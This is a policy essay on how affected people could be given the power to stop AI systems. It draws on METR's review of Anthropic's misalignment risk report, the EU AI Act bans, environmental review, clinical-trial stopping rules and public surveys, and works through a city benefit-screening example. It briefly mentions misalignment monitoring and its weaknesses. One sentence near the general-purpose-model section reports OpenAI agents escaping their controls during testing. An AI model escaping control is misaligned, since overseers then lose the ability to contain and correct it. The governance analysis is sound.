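In October 2026 METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers had not intended. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

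That distinction matters because the models are becoming more capable. An argument that one model is too weak to cause a catastrophe may not hold for the next model, even if the safeguards are just as good. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

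Like Amsterdam's Participation Council, METR could only advise. It could not order Anthropic to stop using a model, or even to fix its monitoring. Its technical expertise and access to unpublished evidence helped it identify weaknesses that the public could not have seen, but did not give it a veto. Anthropic itself writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate, which METR had no authority to do.

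Even access can be hard to get. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access for evaluating safety, but the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Government evaluators don't necessarily have more power. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

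OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on shared limits and show that their safeguards work before crossing each one. A summary of the plan, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), notes that the plan does not specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check. Shared limits could solve the problem that worries Anthropic, because a company that stopped would know its competitors had to stop too. Developers would still need someone who could make an unwilling competitor comply.

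### When the law rules out a whole category

Legislators can ban a kind of system without waiting for a test of each one. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited several practices, including some forms of social scoring and collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. It also forbids using profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. This ban resembles what opponents of family risk scores want, but it would not cover Allegheny County's tool even in Europe, because the tool predicts the removal of a child by a court rather than a crime.

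The newest prohibition covers "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A standard safety evaluation would be of little use here. An app that produced more convincing images would work better and do more harm, so the objection is to the app's purpose.

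The EU amendment that added this ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties require providers to assess and document systems used for purposes such as deciding who receives public benefits. Legislators thus banned one narrow purpose quickly while giving companies and agencies more time to prepare for assessments of many others.

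A ban of this kind comes closest to "never", though a later parliament could repeal it. Unlike METR and the Participation Council, the elected body that passes it has the power to enforce it. Its weakness is that legislators must define the category in advance. They may define it so narrowly that harmful systems escape, or so broadly that it blocks useful ones nobody has had a chance to test.

Defining the category is especially hard when a system has no single purpose. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected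 in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the definitions would cover existing systems. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

An inspector can usually tell what a nudification app is for by looking at it, but someone has to test a general-purpose model to find out whether it has a forbidden ability. The company that trained the model has the best access to it and the most to lose from the result. A law like the one Sanders and Casar propose would therefore still depend on safety evaluations, but the developer could no longer decide what to do about the results.

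## How a safety evaluation could give affected people a stop option

A public agency or an AI developer could give affected people a real chance to stop a system by combining six practices:

1. Compare the system with having no system, using the same measures for both.
2. Ask affected people whether it should exist before committing money to it.
3. Put the question to a panel that has its own advisers.
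4. Record objections to the system's existence separately from requests for changes.
5. Require a named official to accept the panel's answer or publish reasons for rejecting it.
6. Set conditions for asking again after a refusal.

Other institutions already use most of these in some form, but nobody appears to have combined them in the safety evaluation of an AI system.

### Measuring the alternative of doing nothing

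American environmental law requires federal agencies to consider not acting. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, an agency must publish a detailed statement on any major project it proposes that would significantly affect the environment. Before 2023, the Act required the statement to discuss alternatives. The amended text, in the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy*, also requires the agency to analyze the negative environmental effects of not going ahead, "in the case of a no action alternative".

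A city could compare a risk model with a no-system alternative in the same way. The statute mentions only the harms of doing nothing, so the city would also need to consider the benefits doing nothing can have, such as leaving residents' records where they are.

The statute requires alternatives to be feasible and to meet the proposal's "purpose and need", which suggests that an agency could avoid a fair comparison by defining its purpose narrowly. If a city defines its purpose as scoring benefit applicants, no alternative without a score can qualify. Hiring extra caseworkers could qualify if the purpose were correcting payment errors instead.

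The federal government has weakened the requirement. Harvard EELP, a programme that tracks environmental law, notes that guidance from February 2025 told agencies to consider the no-action alternative only if it is "feasible". The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) then finalised the repeal of the council's rules for carrying out the act.

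An agency that has thoroughly compared the alternatives may still choose its original project. In May 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that NEPA is "purely procedural", as *NEPA Without CEQ* (2026) explains. Harvard EELP nevertheless reports many cases in which the process improved agencies' decisions. A no-system comparison could likewise help a panel understand what it would give up by refusing a tool, but a separate rule would have to give the panel the power to refuse.

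### Asking before the contract

The environmental statement must also list any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of federal resources. For a risk model, such commitments might include signing a contract with a developer and transferring residents' data. A city could list these commitments and consult affected people before making any of them.

The Situate AI Guidebook already gives agencies questions to discuss at this early stage. Canada requires federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they deploy an automated system, but by then an agency may already have paid for the system. The 2026 programme of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, included a workshop on these assessments. The workshop's organisers think agencies' published answers rest on unstated assumptions, including about what counts as harm. People who join the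 process late may never get to challenge those assumptions.

### Stopping rules from clinical trials

Medical researchers often have to decide whether to end a trial early. Many trials have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who review the results while the trial is running. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, recommends that the committee agree on a written charter, ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter sets out what data the members will see and what they can recommend.

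A committee can recommend stopping a trial because the treatment seems harmful, because it clearly works, or because the trial no longer has a reasonable chance of showing that the treatment works. This last reason is called futility. An agency could adopt the same rule for a risk model.

The FDA guidance usually requires less proof to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. It also warns that checking the data repeatedly can produce false results. If a treatment has no effect and the committee tests the accumulating results five times, with a 5 percent risk of error each time, it has about a 14 percent chance of finding an effect at least once. Statisticians therefore set stricter thresholds in advance for each check.

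These rules depend on outcomes that people can count. The committee also has no power to stop the trial. It only advises the sponsor, usually a company or research institution, and the sponsor decides.

### A panel that may include objectors

The FDA guidance advises against appointing people with strong views about the treatment, because they may not judge the data objectively. This makes sense if the question is whether a drug causes heart attacks. But a city that applied the same rule would exclude a benefit applicant who opposes all risk scoring, removing her objection before anyone voted on it. A city would do better to have technical experts check the measurements and a separate panel of affected people judge whether the tool should exist.

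American rules already involve both experts and communities in medical research on people who can't consent, such as unconscious patients who need immediate treatment. The eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* requires researchers to consult representatives of the communities the patients will come from and publicly disclose the risks before the study begins. Researchers must also set up an independent data monitoring committee. The communities can't veto the study, because an ethics review board decides whether to approve it.

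The panel would also need advisers who don't work for the city or the developer. The Scandinavian unions and the home care patients in Missouri both had such help. A panel could hire a statistician to explain the no-system comparison and a lawyer to explain what the city may do with residents' records.

### Objections to terms and objections to existence

HIV prevention trials in the early 2000s show why the kind of objection people make matters. Researchers planned to test whether a daily pill, tenofovir, could protect sex workers in Cambodia from infection. They hoped to recruit 960 women, according to *Media reporting of tenofovir trials in Cambodia and Cameroon*. In July 2004, after protests by activists and representatives of the participants, the Cambodian prime minister stopped the trial before recruitment began.

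*The Abandoned Trials of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV* lists the protesters' main complaints. They said the researchers offered too little counselling, and no medical care or insurance for women who became infected or suffered side effects. They also said that the communities had little part in designing the trial and that nobody had shown the drug was safe for healthy people to take long term.

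Most of these were objections to the terms of the trial. Researchers could have addressed several of them by paying for care and changing the design, but someone who opposed any testing of the drug on healthy women would still have wanted the trial stopped. The Cambodian health ministry gave no official reasons for the decision, so researchers had no official list of conditions to meet.

The stop may also have done harm. Lange (2005), in *We Must Not Let Protestors Derail Trials of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV*, accused a few activist groups of holding the international AIDS community hostage. He pointed out that nearly 14,000 people became infected every day in 2004 and that women needed protection that did not depend on a partner's consent. Later trials elsewhere found that pills containing tenofovir can prevent infection in people who take them as prescribed. This is a good reason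 to make a refusal reversible, though it doesn't show that the protesters were wrong about insurance or counselling.

A panel could therefore vote separately on whether members would accept any version of the system and on what changes they would want if it went ahead. Members could then propose changes without weakening a "no" to the system itself. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the city turned the Participation Council's reasons for stopping Smart Check into a list of improvements.

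### An answer from a named official, and a way to reopen the question

A "responsible official" issues environmental statements, and outside agencies' comments accompany the proposal through the rest of the review. A panel's vote could likewise accompany a proposed AI system through its review. One official would then have to either stop the project or publish a reply to the objections, and the public would know whom to hold responsible.

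An agency could also undermine a refusal by asking again a few months later, or a developer could take the same tool to another city. The emergency research rules offer a partial remedy. If a review board rejects a study, it must give its reasons in writing, and the sponsor must send them to the regulator and to any other board reviewing a substantially equivalent study. Cities could likewise require developers to disclose earlier refusals and the reasons for them, so that a second city would know why the first refused the tool, even if it could still approve it.

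If a decision to stop a tool included conditions for reopening the question, the tool's supporters would know what evidence could change the decision, and opponents wouldn't have to fight a slightly different version of the tool every year.

| Part | Where people have used something similar | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No-system alternative | US environmental reviews | Measuring it routinely for AI systems |
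| Question before spending | Early-stage guidebooks for agencies | Letting affected people answer it with power to stop |
| Panel with its own advisers | Scandinavian union projects | A standing panel for an AI evaluation |
| Separate record of objections to existence | Academic surveys | Using that record in an official decision |
| Official who complies or explains | Environmental reviews, which require a statement but not compliance | A duty to answer a panel's refusal of an AI system |
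| Conditions for reopening | AI developers' temporary halts | Conditions that affected people help to set |

### What the public has been asked about AI models

AI companies have consulted the public mostly about how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals online. Anthropic turned the most widely supported proposals into a set of written principles, called a "constitution", and trained a small model to follow it.

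This gave people real influence over a model's training, which few consultations do. But the purpose was to produce a list of rules, so even a unanimous vote against building chatbots could not have appeared in it.

The same year, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. The company said it did not intend the results to be binding, at least at first. A team could have used a grant to design a process that let people reject a model, but OpenAI did not promise to stop building a model that people rejected. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people on its rules for model behaviour and changed some of the rules in response.

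Also in 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with several companies, including Meta, on a public forum about AI agents. The forum covered how agents should work with people, so it too began after the decision to build them.

Two sessions on the 2026 FAccT conference programme considered not building. One was about what people could achieve with AI if developers stopped pursuing artificial general intelligence (systems at least as capable as people across most tasks). The other was about ways of resisting and refusing AI. Participants could have concluded "do not build", but they were at an academic conference and had no authority over any developer, so neither session gave the public a stop option.

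### Surveys that allow the answer "no"

Researchers have shown that it is possible to ask ordinary people directly. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, described possible AI systems to 197 people and asked whether each should be developed. They gave 100 of these people five systems that would do a job people now do. The researchers' average scores imply these results:

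| AI system | Share who would develop it |
|---|---|
| IT support specialist | 83% |
| Telemarketer | 63% |
| Government eligibility interviewer | About 59% |
| Lawyer | 52% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% |

The same people therefore approved some uses and rejected others. They also distinguished between what should exist and what they wanted for themselves. Although 63 percent would develop the telemarketer, only 46 percent would use it. A company that measured approval by counting users could overestimate or underestimate it.

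Participants also had to describe what would change their minds. One participant would allow the eligibility interviewer if it only read and screened applications without making decisions. Across all ten systems in the study, 53 percent of answers mentioned how well the system worked and 42 percent mentioned its effects on society. Hardly anyone wrote that nothing would change their mind, but people with firm objections may have felt obliged to give a condition because everyone was asked for one.

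People who had often experienced discrimination were less willing to see the job-related systems developed. If those people are also more likely to be wrongly investigated, an average across the whole population could hide their opposition.

An earlier survey, *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), asked 295 Americans to choose a use of AI and describe the harms and benefits of two futures, one in which developers built it and one in which they never did or the government banned it. Participants then decided whether the use should be developed, and 83 percent said it should.

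Participants' ratings of the harm from *not* developing their chosen AI use predicted their decisions best, which supports including a no-system alternative in an evaluation. The survey can't show that thinking about this alternative changed anyone's decision, because everyone had to consider it. Participants also chose the uses themselves, and people probably think more readily of uses they would like, so the 83 percent doesn't measure support for AI in general.

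Of the 17 percent who said no, about 55 percent also thought that current general-purpose AI, as the researchers described it, shouldn't exist. The rest objected only to the particular use. A panel could ask the same two questions to find out whether its members were rejecting a risk score or all AI.

Opinion polls give a broader but less precise picture. In September 2026, AP-NORC polled 2,140 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76 percent chose "too quickly", as did 54 percent of Republicans.

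People who answered "too quickly" want slower development, but they were not asked whether developers should stop building any particular model. They could still want a better medical chatbot next year. In addition, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, which makes it harder for elected officials to claim that the public has already authorised them to reject a panel's advice.

### A city's benefit-screening tool

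Suppose a city wants a model to choose which benefit applications to investigate. It receives 10,000 applications a year, of which 600 contain a serious error. Before it signs a contract, it publishes the following invented forecasts:

| Per year | Current practice | Second caseworker reviews each referral | Risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 1,000 | 800 | 900 |
| Errors found | 400 | 400 | 450 |
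| Needless investigations | 600 | 400 | 450 |

Compared with current practice, the model finds 50 more errors and avoids 150 needless investigations. The comparison with a second caseworker is less clear, because the model would find 50 more errors but also lead to 50 more needless investigations and score all 10,000 applicants. If a city left out the middle column, its decision would look much easier than it was.

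The city sets up a panel of 20 people. It draws 12 by lot from recent applicants and reserves 4 places for people it investigated needlessly. The other 4 are for people who fell into debt because the city found an error too late, since the model might have helped them. The city pays the members and gives them a budget to hire their own adviser. They vote by secret ballot, so no one has to oppose the benefits office in public.

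Suppose 12 members say they wouldn't accept any model that scores applicants, 5 say they would accept one with changes, such as removing age from the model, and 3 say they would accept the proposal as it is. The official responsible for benefits then has 60 days to cancel the project or publish a reply, and can't sign a contract in the meantime.

Removing age would satisfy some of the 5 members who asked for changes, but it wouldn't answer the other 12. The official would have to explain why finding 50 more errors was worth scoring everyone. The official might be able to do this if late discovery had left many families with large debts. The city council could then judge the explanation. It would have to be more convincing if the council had adopted a rule requiring a larger majority to overrule a panel.

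If the panel refused and the official agreed, the city would also record what could reopen the question. A trial in another city showing that a model greatly reduced debt might be one condition. A small improvement in accuracy wouldn't count, because the 12 members had not objected to the model's accuracy. After three years, a new panel could consider the question, since many of the people applying for benefits would be new.

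If the panel accepted the model instead, the city could start a trial and randomly assign applications to the model or to the second caseworker. The trial's charter might require stopping for harm if chance alone would produce a result that bad less than 5 percent of the time. Adopting the model early might require stronger evidence, with a threshold of 0.5 percent.

Suppose that at the first check, after 1,000 applications in each group, the model had caused 60 needless investigations and the second caseworker 40. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large against the model about 2 percent of the time, so the city would stop the trial. If the model had caused 40 and the caseworker 60, the equally strong evidence in the model's favour would not be enough to adopt it early, and the trial would continue. The charter would also need limits for particular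 groups of applicants, because needless investigations could fall overall while rising for migrants or women.

This procedure would add months and some expense. If a tool saved very little, the cost of the panel might be a good reason to choose the second caseworker instead. If the tool were urgent, the city could shorten the deadlines, but it would still need to ask the question before signing the contract.

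### A general-purpose model

The same procedure is much harder to apply when an AI developer is about to begin its largest training run and plans to release a model that can write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on a computer.

One difficulty is that a widely used model could affect billions of people, including many who never use it. An assembly of 1,000 people chosen by lot could represent broad public opinion quite well but still leave out those with the most at stake. If the model would seriously harm one person in 10,000, the assembly would have only about a 10 percent chance of including any of them.

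Nobody knows all of a model's uses in advance. A county might use the model to summarise families' case files even if the developer never considered child welfare. The developer could ask separate panels about particular uses. Benefit applicants could decide whether agencies may use the model to screen them, and patients could decide whether it may be used for medical advice. The developer's terms could prohibit a use until the relevant panel accepted it.

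The survey by Mun and colleagues supports this approach, since people's answers varied widely by use. The eCFR rule on emergency research is also a precedent. Researchers can't know who will have the next accident, so they consult the communities those patients are likely to come from. A developer could likewise consult groups that a foreseeable use would affect, even if it can't identify the individuals.

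But panels for particular uses can't deal with every harm. Thieves could steal an unreleased model, or the model could escape its controls during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Limits on use also don't help someone who thinks a model this capable shouldn't exist. A body that considers the model as a whole needs to address these risks and objections before training.

A panel of affected people would need to know what similar models can do, but the developer may have good reasons to keep some test results secret. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a weapon could be dangerous. Clinical trials have a partial solution, in which a monitoring committee sees results that the researchers and patients can't, then makes a recommendation without revealing them. Similarly, an independent technical committee could examine the secret tests and tell the panel how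 serious the danger was and how confident the committee was in that judgment.

The panel would have to trust that committee, and this would give experts much of the power that Abramovich and Ma want them to share. The panel could choose some of the committee's members, and experts who disagreed could publish a separate summary. The panel would still know less about the evidence than a city panel that could inspect every figure.

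Competition makes it hard to define what would happen without the system. If a rival would release a similar model three months later, refusing this one might prevent only three months of misuse, and people would also lose three months of its benefits. Refusal would do more to prevent harms that come from this developer's own poor security. An evaluation should therefore distinguish harms that a rival would probably cause anyway from those that depend on who builds the model.

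The panel could also vote separately on whether the developer should stop alone and whether it should stop if its main rivals did too. Suppose 30 percent said yes to the first question and 70 percent to the second. The developer would have little support for stopping alone, but governments would have evidence that most panelists wanted a joint halt. If the developer asked only the first question, it could report that most panelists wanted it to continue.

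The chief executive could be the named official and promise to publish a reply before training began. A refusal might be reconsidered once the developer had fixed a security problem or governments had agreed on shared limits. But the chief executive would have a strong financial reason to reject the panel's answer and couldn't be voted out. Without a law or regulator to enforce the result, this version of the procedure would give the public a better hearing but no power to veto the training.

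### When a panel makes a decision look fair

A panel without the power to stop a tool could make matters worse, because an agency might spend months consulting people, ignore their refusal and then describe the tool as the product of public participation. Abramovich and Ma warn that companies may assume people who reject a technology will become users once their complaints are resolved. *Power to the People?* (2022) supports wider participation in AI but calls for scrutiny of how participation is misused and whom it is supposed to serve.

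Publishing the votes would make this harder. If 12 of 20 members rejected every version of a tool, the city couldn't honestly report that the panel had helped to improve it. The panel could also control its own report and keep the right to resign publicly. But an agency that expects bad publicity to pass may still go ahead. Some people would also reasonably prefer to protest from outside, as the coalition in St. Paul did.

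A veto would answer the objection more fully, but a panel might block a tool that would have helped people outside the panel. The HIV trials show that this risk can be serious. A city could limit it by making a veto expire after a fixed period.

An agency that has already decided to build a tool should tell people so and ask them only about its terms. Those people can then decide whether to spend their time helping to improve the tool or opposing it.
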